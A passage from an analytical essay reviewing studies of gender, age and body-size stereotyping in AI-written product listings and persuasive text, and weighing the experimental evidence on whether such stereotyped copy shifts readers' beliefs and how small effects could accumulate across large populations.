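Stanford University (2025) reports a similar swap outside marketing, in which ChatGPT wrote résumés that made hypothetical women younger and less experienced than hypothetical men, even when it started from the same information. A list of suspicious phrases would probably miss this, because a graduation date or a short work history is not a stereotyped phrase.

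### How large the gap in calls to action is

The researchers compared the rates of calls to action, such as "order today" and "don't miss out", for the men's and women's products that happened to be in each sample, rather than for counterfactual pairs. For GPT-3.5, the rates were 27.0 and 21.5 per cent, with a reported Z of 4.632. Z is the gap divided by its standard error, the amount by which such a gap typically varies by chance.

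A reader can use Z to work out roughly how many listings the comparison involved. With two groups of equal size n and an average rate of 24.25 per cent,

n = 2 × 0.2425 × 0.7575 × 4.632² ÷ 0.055² ≈ 2,600.

The paper's appendix lists 2,649 women's and 2,250 men's clothing items for GPT-3.5, which would give a Z of about 4.5. This is close enough to the reported value to suggest that the comparison covered roughly those items and that the arithmetic is right.

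A high Z means the gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but the gap can still be small. Here the difference is one extra call to action for every 18 men's listings. Cohen's h, an effect size for comparing two percentages, is about 0.13, and researchers conventionally call 0.2 small. The gap for eBay's own model was only 2.9 percentage points, with a Z of 2.250.

The product mix could explain part of either gap. Perhaps the models write more calls to action for trainers than for evening dresses, and men's departments contain more trainers. The researchers already had 25,000 paired descriptions from each model, and counting the calls to action in those would have largely settled the question.

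### When the prompt names the reader

eBay's tool receives the department as a fact about the product. In several other tests, researchers told the model who would read the text, which invites it to tailor the message.

Yilmaz and Ashqar (2025), in *Towards Equitable AI*, had ChatGPT write 1,700 slogans for a savings product, about 100 for each of 17 audiences. One audience was "any individual", and the others differed in gender, age, marital status, income or education. They then counted words from four lists covering empowerment, finance, product benefits and personalisation. Slogans for women scored 14.0 per cent on their measure of empowerment language, and slogans for men scored 3.5 per cent.

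There is something wrong with the numbers behind this result. Women score four times as high as men on all four lists, including finance and benefits. The scores of the three age groups are in the ratio 5:3:2 on every list, and those of the three income groups are in the ratio 6:3:1. Real slogans that emphasised different themes for different people would be unlikely to produce the same ratios for every theme. The paper also contradicts itself, because low earners have the highest score for financial terms in the results table, while the text says that they encounter such terms less often than high earners. The percentages are not safe to use, but the individual slogans are still worth reading. One for women, for example, begins "Savings made beautiful".

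In *Who Gets Which Message*, Islam (2026) tested GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large by having them write messages about energy and climate. The prompts specified a gender, an age group and a position for or against fossil fuels. An initial set had only 48 messages, too few for most statistical tests. The prompts for a larger set of 1,320 messages also specified a US region and a theme such as patriotism or health. This set had 220 messages for each gender from each model.

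All three models used more confident wording for men, with more words like "will" and "must" and fewer like "might" and "could". Calculated from the published test statistics, the gap is between 0.28 and 0.35 standard deviations, which is modest but consistent. Mistral Large gave slightly more commands to women, with 2.30 imperatives per message compared with 2.10 for men. The other two models leaned the same way, but by amounts that chance could explain. On eBay, the men's listings had more calls to action. An imperative in a climate message differs from "order now", but together the two results make it hard to argue that language models generally direct more commands at one gender.

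Islam also combined confidence, commands and a measure of active verbs into a single persuasion index. The published averages for the three parts don't add up to those for the index, perhaps because messages with no relevant verbs drop out of one calculation. The separate measures are therefore safer to compare. The test also covered only one political topic, and it measured how the messages were worded, not whether they persuaded people.

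Pauli, Barrett and colleagues (2026) tested a broader set of 13 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, in *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text*. They wrote 150 pairs of requests for personal messages and 150 pairs for political arguments. In one pair, both requests were for a message asking a coworker to swap lunch shifts, but the coworker was female in one and male in the other. GPT-4o compared the two replies in each pair on 19 qualities, scoring each difference from −3 to 3.

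Models that act as judges can favour whichever text they read first, so the researchers had GPT-4o score every pair in both orders. They reversed the sign of the second score and averaged the two, which cancels a constant preference for the first text but keeps real differences between the texts. For example, a judge that always gave the first text one extra point would produce scores of +1 and, after the sign reversal, −1, which average to zero.

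Every model showed the same stereotyped pattern, writing warmer, politer and more relationship-focused messages to women and more direct and more task-focused messages to men. When asked to persuade a sibling to learn a language, Llama 3.3 wrote to a brother that it could be a "game-changer" for their careers and to a sister that it would be a chance for quality time together. The gap in personal messages was significantly larger for GPT-5 than for the older GPT-4.1. This is evidence against the idea that stereotypes fade as models improve, but it rests on GPT-4o's judgement and concerns messages to acquaintances rather than product copy.

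A prompt can also signal gender without stating it. *Subtle Signals, Gendered Outputs*, a study by ARF, an advertising research organisation, and the Marketing Science Institute, had GPT-5 write requests for a birthday shopping list. For 300 of them, the researchers specified traits associated with feminine or masculine speech, such as hedging or directness, without mentioning gender. For another 300, they specified gender. The requests based on traits varied more than those based on gender.

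This is partly circular, because the researchers asked for hedging and politeness and then measured the resulting style. They also left the effect on the recommendations for a later phase. But it points to something the department swap misses, which is the effect of the seller's own phrasing. One seller might type "warm coat, hardly worn" and another "gorgeous cosy coat, hope you love it!", and the tool could respond to the tone of each. A thorough test would vary the phrasing as well as the department.

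### When software judges the advertisement

Many of these tests use one model to judge another, and the judge may have the same bias. *The Face of Persuasion* (Aghazadeh and Kovashka, 2025) tested for this by generating advertising images, editing the race or gender of the person shown, and asking three models that can read images which version was more persuasive. With six racial groups, an unbiased judge would choose each about 16.7 per cent of the time. GPT-4o chose white people 27.4 per cent of the time, QwenVL 22.0 per cent and InternVL 18.5 per cent. In one case a model chose a white woman over an otherwise identical Black woman because she looked "more elegant".

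The judges disagreed about gender. GPT-4o and InternVL preferred women overall, and QwenVL preferred men.

Differences in image quality could also explain the race result. The editing instruction was to replace "the white person" in an image with someone else, so the white version seems to have been the original and the others edited copies. If editing made the pictures slightly worse, a judge could prefer the white version for that reason. The researchers also gave written descriptions of the images to text-only judges, which did not show the same preference. They suspect that developers have done more to reduce bias in text models, but flaws in the edited images would produce the same pattern. No people rated the pairs, so the experiment can't show which version would have persuaded a shopper.

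If a marketplace's tool writes ten drafts or generates ten pictures and a second model picks the best, the marketplace should take possible bias in the second model seriously. That bias would affect what shoppers see even if the ten candidates are balanced.

### Testing in other languages

The eBay study covered only English, which is a serious limitation for a tool sold across the EU. *EuroGEST* (Rowe, Klimaszewski and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 openly available models in 30 European languages, using about 71,000 sentences tied to 16 stereotypes. The University of Edinburgh's plain-language account, *Gendered by Design*, gives the example "I vacuumed the entire house", followed by "she said" or "he said". In Polish, the verb "vacuumed" itself shows whether the speaker is a man or a woman.

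The researchers calculated the probability each model assigned to the two versions of a sentence, without asking it to write anything. Models often assign higher probabilities to masculine forms in general because these are more common in their training text, so a higher score for "he" proves little by itself. The researchers therefore divided the average masculine score for sentences about male stereotypes by the average for sentences about female ones. Averages of 0.60 and 0.50, for example, would give a result of 1.2, and anything above 1 indicates stereotyping.

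Thirteen of the 16 stereotypes appeared consistently. The models most strongly linked women with beauty, empathy and neatness, and men with leadership, strength, toughness and professionalism. The other three stereotypes, that women are weak and that men are providers or sexual, did not appear as expected. Larger models showed stronger stereotypes than smaller ones, and training a model to follow instructions did not reliably reduce its stereotyping.

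A model that assigns a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence won't necessarily write one in a coat listing, so this test can show where to look for stereotypes but can't predict what shoppers will read. Google's software translated the sentences from English, though professional translators who checked a sample agreed with the gender labels 96 per cent of the time. The 16 stereotypes may also fit English-speaking countries better than others. For a marketplace in Poland or Italy, the sensible next step would be to run the department swap in its own language and have native speakers read the results.

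### Models from 2026

No published study appears to have repeated the eBay procedure on a model from 2026. The nearest evidence is in *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* (Bolzoni and Capraro, 2026), which tested ten models released between April 2025 and June 2026, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5. The study used 20 pairs of childlike phrases about things such as dolls or action figures. It showed each phrase to every model ten times and asked the model to imagine the writer's name, age and gender.

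An index of 0 means a model always gave the stereotyped answer, and 1 means it always gave the opposite. Naming a non-binary writer counts as halfway between the two. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Mistral Small 4 departed from the stereotype more often for masculine phrases, although the result for Sonnet weakened when the researchers removed three control pairs that stated the writer's gender. Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4-Flash and Qwen3.6 departed from it more often for feminine phrases. Qwen3.6 attributed every masculine phrase to a boy. The other five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, showed no significant difference.

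Those five models can still be biased, because the test for a difference only measures whether a model treats the two sets of phrases alike. GPT-5.5 scored 0.098 for feminine phrases and 0.093 for masculine ones, and Claude Fable 5 scored 0.115 and 0.120. All four scores are near zero, so both models usually gave the stereotyped answer, and did so about equally for girls and boys. After allowing for the control pairs and for non-binary answers, somewhere between 70 and 90 per cent of their answers matched the stereotype.

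The question pushes a model towards stereotypes because the model must invent a writer from one clue, whereas a listing tool doesn't need to guess who plays with a doll. The experiment shows that 2026 models still make these associations and that results differ between suppliers, so a marketplace can't assume that a newer model is free of them or that eBay's percentages apply to it.

### When a difference in wording is a harm

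These measurements can detect differences in copy, but they don't show that the differences harm anyone. Shops have long described men's and women's clothes differently, and some buyers presumably want them to. Pauli and colleagues themselves accept that personalisation may be desirable in many applications.

This objection is strong against some of the counts, such as the one for calls to action. If phrases like "order today" help sell clothes, the 5.5-point gap means that people selling women's clothes get weaker copy from the tool. If the phrases annoy shoppers, the gap is worse for men who are shopping. The count can't show which group is at a disadvantage. Kelly and colleagues also count phrases such as "boys and girls" and "moms and dads", because these leave out non-binary people. Such phrases appeared in about 11 per cent of baby-item descriptions and 6 per cent of toy descriptions.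 But many readers would see "boys and girls" on a toy as an improvement on "boys".

The objection is weaker against the counterfactual pairs. The model received the same facts about the children's jeans both times, so those facts don't justify promising toughness to one child and a flattering silhouette to the other. For each telltale word or phrase, a tester can check whether the seller's information supports it and whether it describes the product or the person. "Durable" describes the jeans, though it may be unsupported, while "turn heads everywhere you go" describes what the wearer supposedly wants. Unsupported claims about people are the strongest candidates for representational harm, though a word count can't show whether they affect readers.

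### The missing comparison with human sellers

Without a human-written baseline, the eBay percentages don't show whether GPT-3.5 uses the listed body-size phrases more often than people do. GPT-3.5 used them in 10.1 per cent of its descriptions. If people selling second-hand clothes use them in 10 per cent of theirs, the tool has changed almost nothing, but if people use them in 2 per cent, it has made them about five times as common.

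A private seller might write only "worn twice, small mark on cuff", while the tool produces a full paragraph, which has more room for careless phrases. For a fair comparison, a tester would need to match the products and count these phrases per hundred words as well as per listing. The count per listing matters because a tool that writes three times as much may expose shoppers to more stereotypes even if its rate per word is no higher.

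Most studies that compare AI and human advertising measure which sells better. Syracuse University's *Newhouse Research Finds AI Ads Fall Short on Sales Impact* (2026) describes a test in which two of the university's faculty members and the research firm Ipsos had 3,000 Americans evaluate 20 advertisements for ten brands. The human-made advertisements did better on predicted short-term sales. In *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025), the AI-written advertisements received 51.1 per cent of clicks and the human-written ones 48.9 per cent. Neither result shows whether AI or human advertisements stereotype more.

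The evidence on images is partial, but AI does better than real advertising in some respects. Aghazadeh and Kovashka compared real advertisements with images from four AI set-ups, using software to classify the people shown. It classed 73 per cent of the people in the real advertisements as white, compared with between 43 and 70 per cent in the generated images. Men made up 64 per cent of the people in the real advertisements. Their share was slightly lower in two of the AI set-ups, at 59 and 62 per cent, but much higher in the other two, at 75 and 84 per cent.

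So switching from human to AI advertising could improve racial balance and worsen gender balance, depending on the generator. The comparison may also be biased in AI's favor, because the real advertisements come from a collection published in 2017 and advertisers may have changed their casting since then.

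## Whether stereotyped advertising changes people

Stereotyped copy can do long-term harm only if it changes what readers believe, want or do. No published experiment appears to have tested this with ordinary product descriptions. The nearest evidence comes from experiments with television commercials, online images, and AI tools that advise people or help them write. Many of these experiments found that biased material shifted people's answers, but almost all measured the shift within the same session.

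### Mirror or mould

Marketing scholars argued over a broader version of this question in the 1980s. In a 1986 article, Richard Pollay called advertising a "distorted mirror". He argued that advertisers reflect only the values that help them sell, and that repeating these values strengthens them at the expense of others. Morris Holbrook replied a year later that Pollay was treating advertising as a single force. In Holbrook's view, many separate advertisers address different audiences, and each does best by appealing to values its audience already holds.

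Both men could be right, because an advertisement can reflect a stereotype and also help sustain it. The order in which advertisements and attitudes change is therefore better evidence than the resemblance between advertisements and society. If advertising moulds society, advertisements should change before attitudes do, and if it mirrors society, they should change afterwards. Martin Eisend examined this in a 2010 meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many earlier studies, of gender roles in advertising. He found that advertisers changed their portrayals after society had changed, which supported the view that advertising mirrors society.

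Eisend's finding is evidence against a strong version of the mould argument, but it is consistent with a weaker one, in which advertisements only slow the decline of a stereotype. In that case, attitudes would still change before advertisements did.

Some attitudes have changed a great deal even though stereotyped portrayals remain common. Santoniccolo, Trombetta and colleagues (2023) report in *Gender and Media Representations*, a review of 87 articles, that people now rate women's competence and intelligence above men's. They link such shifts to women's greater participation in paid work and higher education, which apparently outweighed any influence from the media. But people associate warmth and care with women even more strongly than they used to.

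Holbrook's argument fits an AI listing tool less well than an advertising agency, which studies its audience and adapts. A seller who clicks a button and publishes the result hasn't chosen the wording for any audience, and many other sellers get their wording from the same model. The tool mainly reflects its training text, which may not match the values of the marketplace's customers.

By randomly assigning who sees a stereotype, researchers can test whether exposure causes a change, but they can't tell from such an experiment how much ordinary advertising changes people outside the laboratory.

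### Stereotyped commercials and a maths test

*Consuming images* (Davies, Spencer and colleagues, 2002) reports the best-known experiments on stereotyped commercials. They tested stereotype threat, the theory that people who fear confirming a negative stereotype about their group become anxious, and that this anxiety uses up attention they need for the task at hand.

In the first experiment, male and female students who cared about maths watched six commercials that had aired on national television. For half of the students, two of the six showed stereotyped women. One woman bounced on her bed with joy over an acne product, and another could hardly wait to eat brownies from a new mix. The other students saw a woman with detailed knowledge of car engineering and a woman speaking intelligently about health care. On a difficult maths test afterwards, women scored worse than men if they had seen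 the stereotyped commercials, but as well as men if they had seen the others. The stereotyped commercials brought female stereotypes to mind for both sexes, but only women's scores differed between the two groups.

This experiment had no neutral commercials for comparison, so the commercial with the engineer may have raised women's scores, rather than the one with the brownies lowering them. The other two experiments did use neutral commercials. In one, women who had seen the stereotyped commercials attempted fewer maths questions and more verbal ones. In the other, they became less interested in quantitative degrees and careers and more interested in verbal ones. Men's choices did not change.

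These results are relevant to listings because the stereotype involved brownies, which are unrelated to maths. If a stereotype about one subject can affect women's choices about another, a listing that dwells on a girl's silhouette might also affect choices unrelated to clothes.

The samples were small, however. Davies ran a version of the second experiment at the University of Waterloo with 33 men and 34 women, so only about 17 women saw each set of commercials. With groups of that size, a simple comparison reliably detects only gaps of about one standard deviation or more, which is very large. Small studies that find an effect therefore tend to overestimate it. The students were also paying close attention, because the experimenter had told them to expect a memory test on the commercials.

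*Do mass mediated stereotypes harm members of negatively stereotyped groups?* (Appel and Weber, 2017) combined 33 experiments on stereotype threat from advertisements, news and entertainment. The experiments had 1,831 participants in total, or about 55 per experiment. People who saw a negative stereotype of their own group scored 0.38 standard deviations lower on average than people who did not. An effect of that size would put the typical exposed person below about 65 per cent of the unexposed group. People from other groups scored 0.17 standard deviations higher after seeing the stereotype, but chance could explain that difference.

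The true effect is probably smaller than 0.38. Appel and Weber describe stereotype threat as a contested field in which some researchers could not reproduce the original results. Earlier meta-analyses also found signs of publication bias, which arises when studies that find an effect are more likely to be published. Appel and Weber also suggest that media may have weaker effects than the classic experiments, because the threat in those experiments came from the test itself, for example from its instructions, whereas viewers may not connect a commercial with a test they take later.

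A lower test score also doesn't show that a woman's beliefs have changed. Stereotype threat can affect her even if she thinks the stereotype is false, because she worries that others may believe it. The experiments measured test performance and how strongly people identified with an academic subject, mostly under temporary conditions. *Clearing the air* (Davies, Spencer and Steele, 2005) used similar commercials to study whether women would choose to lead a group or take a subordinate role. That choice is closer to a life decision, but the women still made it in a laboratory.

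### Evidence on lasting beliefs

Cultivation theory best fits the long-term claim about eBay's descriptions. According to this theory, repeated exposure to media gradually changes what people think about social groups, including their own.

Much of the evidence is correlational. Santoniccolo and colleagues report that heavy media users tend to support traditional gender roles more strongly, and that several meta-analyses found small but consistent effects on beliefs about gender. But people with traditional views may prefer programmes that reflect them, and age or education could influence both what people watch and what they believe. Researchers can't randomly assign people to ten years of stereotyped television, so these explanations are hard to rule out.

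Even experiments that control what people see can be hard to interpret. Santoniccolo and colleagues describe a study of alcohol advertisements in which participants who believed strongly in gender stereotypes reported stronger intentions to coerce someone sexually after seeing slightly objectifying images of women. Highly objectifying images did not have the same effect. The researchers suggested that viewers saw the highly objectified women as already available. That is possible, but the effect may also be due to chance, since it disappeared when the images were more objectifying.

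The UK's Advertising Standards Authority assessed evidence of this kind in its 2017 report, *Depictions, Perceptions and Harm*, which drew on published research and the views of the public and outside organisations. The report concluded that gender stereotypes in advertising can cause harm by restricting people's choices and aspirations, and a new advertising rule followed. The regulator also said that the evidence did not justify banning, for example, advertisements that show a woman cleaning or a man doing DIY. A listing that associates women's sunglasses with running errands is about as mild as those examples.

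### Online images and online text

*Online images amplify gender bias* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the few experiments that compare pictures with text. Of the 423 American participants, one group searched Google Images for pictures of 22 occupations, another searched Google News for descriptions of them, and both uploaded what they found. A control group searched for unrelated things such as apples and guitars. All three groups rated which gender they associated with each occupation, from −1 for female to 1 for male, and the researchers compared how far the ratings were from zero.

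The image group's ratings were 0.06 further from zero than those of the text and control groups, which differed from each other by only 0.001. On average, people who had read about the occupation "model" rated it −0.32, and people who had looked for pictures for it rated it −0.62.

There are two reasons to be cautious about treating this as good news for a tool that produces only text. First, the texts that people found were much less gendered than the pictures, because a writer can describe an occupation without mentioning anyone's gender. A listing that says "designed for women" does mention it. Second, the comparison was imprecise. It could rule out a text effect of 0.11 or more, but that is almost twice the effect the researchers found for images.

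The experiment also followed up with participants after three days, a long gap for this kind of research. Participants took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly they pair certain ideas, in this case men with science and women with the liberal arts. At the follow-up, only the image group still showed significantly more bias than the control group. Guilbeault and colleagues call their results on implicit bias suggestive, because researchers disagree about the test's reliability and the scores varied more across their own studies than the direct ratings did. Reese (2025), in *AI and Online Images Are Reflecting Flawed Views of Working Women*, a Stanford article about the research, says the exposure lasted 45 minutes. Few people spend that long reading product descriptions in one sitting.

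In a later experiment with 459 people, reported in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) tested how pictures affect beliefs about age. On average, people who had uploaded a picture of a woman for an occupation estimated its workers' age to be 5.46 years lower than people who had uploaded a picture of a man did.

That figure overstates what the pictures did. Participants chose which picture to upload, so someone who already imagined a young woman in the job may have picked a picture of one. A better comparison is with the control group, who saw no pictures of occupations. They estimated that workers in occupations they thought mostly female were 2.15 years younger than workers in occupations they thought mostly male. Among people who had searched for pictures, the gap was 0.84 years wider.

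The paper's summary also says that searching for images amplified bias in hiring preferences. The evidence for this in the main results is mostly a correlation across 54 occupations. The more people associated an occupation with women, the younger they thought an ideal new employee should be. This shows that beliefs about gender and age are correlated, but not that the pictures changed whom anyone would hire. The experiment included no text condition.

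### Learning from a biased AI

Glickman and Sharot (2024) tested AI output directly in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, using pictures of financial managers made by the image generator Stable Diffusion. White men made up 85 per cent of the people in the pictures. The 100 participants first looked at sets of six faces of different races and genders and chose the person most likely to be a financial manager. They then saw the AI pictures, three at a time for 1.5 seconds, and repeated the task.

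The share of choices that went to white men rose from 32.4 to 38.2 per cent. In a control group that saw abstract patterns instead, it fell from 28.4 to 27.3 per cent. The two changes differed by about 7 percentage points, or 0.46 standard deviations, but this estimate is uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1 to 13 points. The participants may also have treated the pictures as information about who does the job, or guessed what the researchers expected.

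Another of their experiments shows how people can pick up a bias through repetition. Participants judged whether groups of faces looked more sad or more happy on average, then saw the answer of an AI that leaned towards "sad". At the start they called 49.9 per cent of the groups sad, which was almost exactly right. By the last block of trials they called 61.4 per cent sad, even though they gave each answer before seeing the AI's. People who saw other participants' answers did not drift towards "sad".

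Part of the difference came from people believing that the answers came from an AI. When the AI disagreed with them, people changed their answer 33 per cent of the time if they knew it was an AI, and 17 per cent if they thought it was a person. A label meant to protect readers might therefore make them trust the content more. But the participants were getting advice on a task they may have thought an AI did better than they could. A shopper has less reason to think that about describing a coat.

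The experiments closest to AI-written prose are in *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (Allan, Azcona and colleagues, 2025). Across four experiments, 782 people looked at faces of young men and women and chose character traits that fitted their first impressions. They judged one set of faces on their own and another with help from what they thought was an AI. In two of the experiments, the help was a short description of the person that GPT-3.5 wrote around traits the researchers had chosen.

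Stereotyped descriptions made people's choices more stereotyped than before. Descriptions that went against the stereotype reversed people's original bias, although this influence spread less well than that of stereotyped descriptions. So AI-written text can influence how people judge others, in either direction. But participants could see the description while they answered, and it described the person they were judging. Someone who picks "gentle" for a woman whom the tool has just called gentle may only be following the tool, without thinking any differently about women.

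A stronger test is to take the AI away and check whether the bias remains. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people classified images in a simulated medical diagnosis, first with a biased AI's recommendations and then without them. They kept making the AI's errors after the recommendations stopped. But the task was new to them, and they had no strong views about it. Shoppers already have years of experience with men and women, which should make them harder to influence.

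None of this establishes how long the effects last. Glickman and Sharot say this needs further research, and they expect the duration to depend on how long people are exposed and how noticeable the bias is.

### Effects on the seller

Sellers also read what the tool writes, though research on listings tends to focus on shoppers. For sellers, the best evidence comes from *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), an experiment in which 1,506 Americans wrote a short post about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others had an assistant based on GPT-3 that suggested how to continue their sentences. The researchers had secretly set it to argue that social media is either good or bad.

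People whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely to argue that social media is good as those who wrote alone, and an assistant that opposed social media had a similar effect in the other direction. Laziness does not fully explain this, since participants wrote 63 per cent of their sentences without accepting any suggestions, and only 11.5 per cent came entirely from the assistant. People who took four to six minutes over their posts were still influenced, though less than those who rushed.

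In a survey afterwards, 45 per cent of participants who wrote with the favourable assistant said that social media is good for society, compared with 35 per cent of those who wrote alone, a shift of 0.22 standard deviations. The critical assistant shifted opinion by 0.19 standard deviations in the other direction. Most participants thought the assistant's suggestions were balanced and reasonable.

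The result is hard to dismiss because the sample was much larger than in most of the other experiments, and assistants that argued opposite sides moved opinion in opposite directions. But the researchers measured opinions in the same session, which took about six minutes on average. People who have just argued for something in writing may also want to stay consistent with it for a while. The researchers deliberately made the assistants one-sided to see what such a tool could do, whereas listing tools are not meant to persuade their sellers of anything about women.

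This applies more to sellers who edit their drafts than to those who don't. A seller who edits twenty drafts a day for women's and men's clothes is writing with a biased assistant, much as the participants were, while one who publishes drafts unread has little chance to absorb anything from them.

### How much carries over to a product description

The experiments differ from ordinary shopping in what people saw, in what they did with it, and in when the researchers measured the effect.

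| Study | What people saw | What they did | Last measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davies and colleagues | Two stereotyped commercials among six | Watched, then took a test or made choices | Same session |
| Guilbeault and colleagues, 2024 | Pictures or texts about 22 occupations | Searched, chose and uploaded | Three days later, implicit test only |
| Glickman and Sharot | AI pictures of financial managers | Viewed them and made choices | Same session |
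| Allan and colleagues | Recommended traits or short descriptions | Used them to judge a face | While the advice was available |
| *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* | One-sided writing suggestions | Wrote a post | Same session |

In every experiment in the table, people had a task that made them pay attention to the material, whereas shoppers may skim a coat listing or skip the sales copy. The material was also usually closely related to the questions that followed. For example, people who had looked at pictures of occupations answered questions about occupations. Only the experiments with commercials found an effect on something apparently unrelated, and they had the smallest samples among those with available figures.

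The wording of a listing also rarely gives a shopper the first cue about gender. A women's coat is already in the women's department, often with a photograph of a woman wearing it. Calling it "flattering" adds little to that, and the photograph may well influence the shopper more than the word does. A fair test would change only the wording and keep the department and photograph the same.

There are still reasons to expect some effect. Glickman and Sharot's participants saw each set of pictures for only 1.5 seconds, so an exposure does not have to be long to have an effect. People also often fail to notice that a tool is influencing them, as the writing experiment showed, so shoppers who say they ignore sales copy could be wrong. And a listing might affect what someone does without changing any belief. A father might buy his daughter a toy kitchen instead of a toy workshop because the description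 says girls will love it, while his views about girls stay the same.

Almost all of these experiments concern stereotypes, but the most common problem in eBay's clothing descriptions was exclusionary wording about body size, such as "fits most men". None of the experiments tested whether a larger woman feels excluded when she reads that a size 4 dress fits most people, or whether reading it still affects how she feels a week later. The closest research is on body image, but much of it concerns sexualised pictures. For men, Santoniccolo and colleagues cite one meta-analysis that found a small average effect of media pressure on body image and another that found no significant effect.

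The experiments make it plausible that stereotyped copy can influence some readers, usually toward the stereotype. One listing probably affects a shopper by much less than the 0.2 standard deviations in the writing experiment, and possibly not at all, because the shopper pays less attention and doesn't write anything. This estimate is an inference from quite different situations. There is even less evidence that such effects last for months or years, since the longest follow-up was three days and used a disputed test.

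### The missing experiment

A direct test would be simple to design. Researchers could build an imitation marketplace where shoppers are randomly assigned to see stereotyped or neutral descriptions of the same products for several weeks. They would record what people bought, then ask about gender roles, body image and children's interests at the end and again some months later. Another group could read listings written by human sellers, which would show whether AI-written copy has any effect that ordinary sales copy does not.

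The difficulty is the number of people required. An 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations would require about 400 people in each group, while an effect of 0.02 would require about 39,000. Few university departments could recruit that many people for weeks of shopping, but a large marketplace has enough customers. It would need their consent and would have to be willing to publish a result that might embarrass it.

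A null result from a small study, such as one with five hundred shoppers, could therefore show that stereotyped listings don't have a large immediate effect, but it could not rule out a very small one.

Studies should also include the people the copy describes. *An exploratory semantic analysis of age-related stereotypes in OpenAI’s GPT 4o model* found that GPT-4o described older adults in positive but stereotyped ways, and it calls for research on how older people respond to such descriptions. Shoppers might find positive stereotypes pleasant, patronising or unremarkable.

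## How small effects could add up over years

A single listing probably affects a reader much less than anything tested in the experiments, so long-term harm would require many tiny effects to add up. This could happen in four ways. The same person could read stereotyped copy again and again. A tiny effect could reach millions of people. Many sellers could publish copy with the same bias because they use the same few AI models. Developers could train new AI models on text generated by older ones. No study appears to have traced any of these effects from product listings to readers' beliefs, so the evidence comes from other kinds of text and from mathematical models.

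### One person, many listings

Suppose that a month of reading stereotyped listings moves someone's view of what suits girls by an amount s, measured in standard deviations. Suppose also that a share d of the shift they have already built up fades each month. If the total shift is now S, next month it will be

S × (1 − d) + s

The total, S, stops growing when the amount that fades each month, d × S, equals the amount that reading adds, s, so it settles at s/d.

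The table shows the result for s = 0.001 standard deviations, 1/200 of the shift in the co-writing experiment. The value of s and the rates of fading are invented.

| Share that fades each month | Time for half of a shift to fade | Total after ten years | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 month | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| 10% | About 7 months | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 2% | Almost 3 years | 0.046 | 0.050 |
| 0% | Never | 0.120 | None |

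The person reads the same listings in every row, but the total after ten years is 60 times as large in the last row as in the first. Multiplying a small monthly effect by 120 months assumes that each month's effect never fades.

Nobody appears to have measured d for stereotyped sales copy. The longest follow-up among the experiments on images and text was three days, which is far too short to estimate it. If half of a shift faded every month, about 93 per cent would remain after three days. If half faded every three years, nearly all of it would remain. Only an extremely precise experiment could tell these cases apart after three days, although the first leads to almost no accumulation and the second to 25 times as much.

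The best evidence that repetition matters comes from Glickman and Sharot's experiment with sad and happy faces, where people drifted towards the AI's bias over successive blocks of trials. But this happened in a single session, so the experiment shows that the effect can build up over an hour and gives little evidence about what happens over years.

The monthly effect may also shrink as exposure continues. Someone who has read a thousand listings that call dresses flattering probably learns little from the next one. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen, 2026) analyses a mathematical model with this property. In the model, people repeatedly write with the help of the same AI, and each time their style moves part of the way towards a weighted average of the style they prefer and the AI's style.

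Suppose a writer prefers to use a certain phrase in 10 per cent of texts and the AI uses it in 30 per cent. If the AI's style has a weight of one quarter, the writer ends up using the phrase in 15 per cent of texts, however many years this goes on. A writer who adapts faster only reaches that level sooner. As with s/d, a steady push against a steady pull leads to a fixed point. The model concerns writing style rather than beliefs, and its simulations use artificial data. It gives a reason to expect a limit but can't show where the limit is.

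### A tiny shift in a large population

A change too small to notice in any one person can still affect how many people hold extreme views. If views follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), 2.28 per cent of people are more than two standard deviations above the average. If everyone moves up by 0.05 standard deviations, people who started at 1.95 now reach that threshold, and the share beyond it rises by about one eighth, to about 2.56 per cent. This adds roughly 2,800 more people per million.

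eBay reports more than 135 million buyers on its *Our Impact* page. A shift of 0.05 among them would put about 380,000 more people past the threshold. A shift of 0.002, the limit in the first row of the table, would put about 15,000 more past it.

The same arithmetic would apply to any slight influence on a large population, including a harmless one, so the numbers can sound alarming even when there is no harm. The arithmetic also assumes that everyone moves in the same direction. If half the readers moved towards a stereotype by 0.05 and the other half, irritated by the copy, moved away from it by the same amount, the share beyond the threshold would hardly change.

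The calculation also doesn't show that crossing the threshold of two standard deviations has any effect. The people who cross it have moved only as far as everybody else. Crossing it matters if behaviour changes at that point, for example if a parent who used to hesitate to buy a daughter a toy workshop now refuses.

### How much commercial text AI writes

The size of the effect across a population depends on how much AI-written copy people see. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, made one of the first large estimates for business text. They attributed up to 24 per cent of the text in corporate press releases to AI in 2024, along with about 18 per cent of text in US consumers' complaints about financial companies. In job advertisements, for which their data ended in October 2023, the share was just under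 10 per cent for small firms and 3 to 4 per cent overall. Growth slowed from late 2023, though Liang and colleagues caution that newer models may have become harder to detect.

More recent figures suggest that growth has continued. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 5 million web pages from 2019 to 2026. They estimate that about 24 per cent of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share was 29.5 per cent on .com sites and 32.8 per cent on English-only pages, but 17.0 per cent on pages with no English. Since January 2025, the overall share had grown by about 8 percentage points a year, faster than before.

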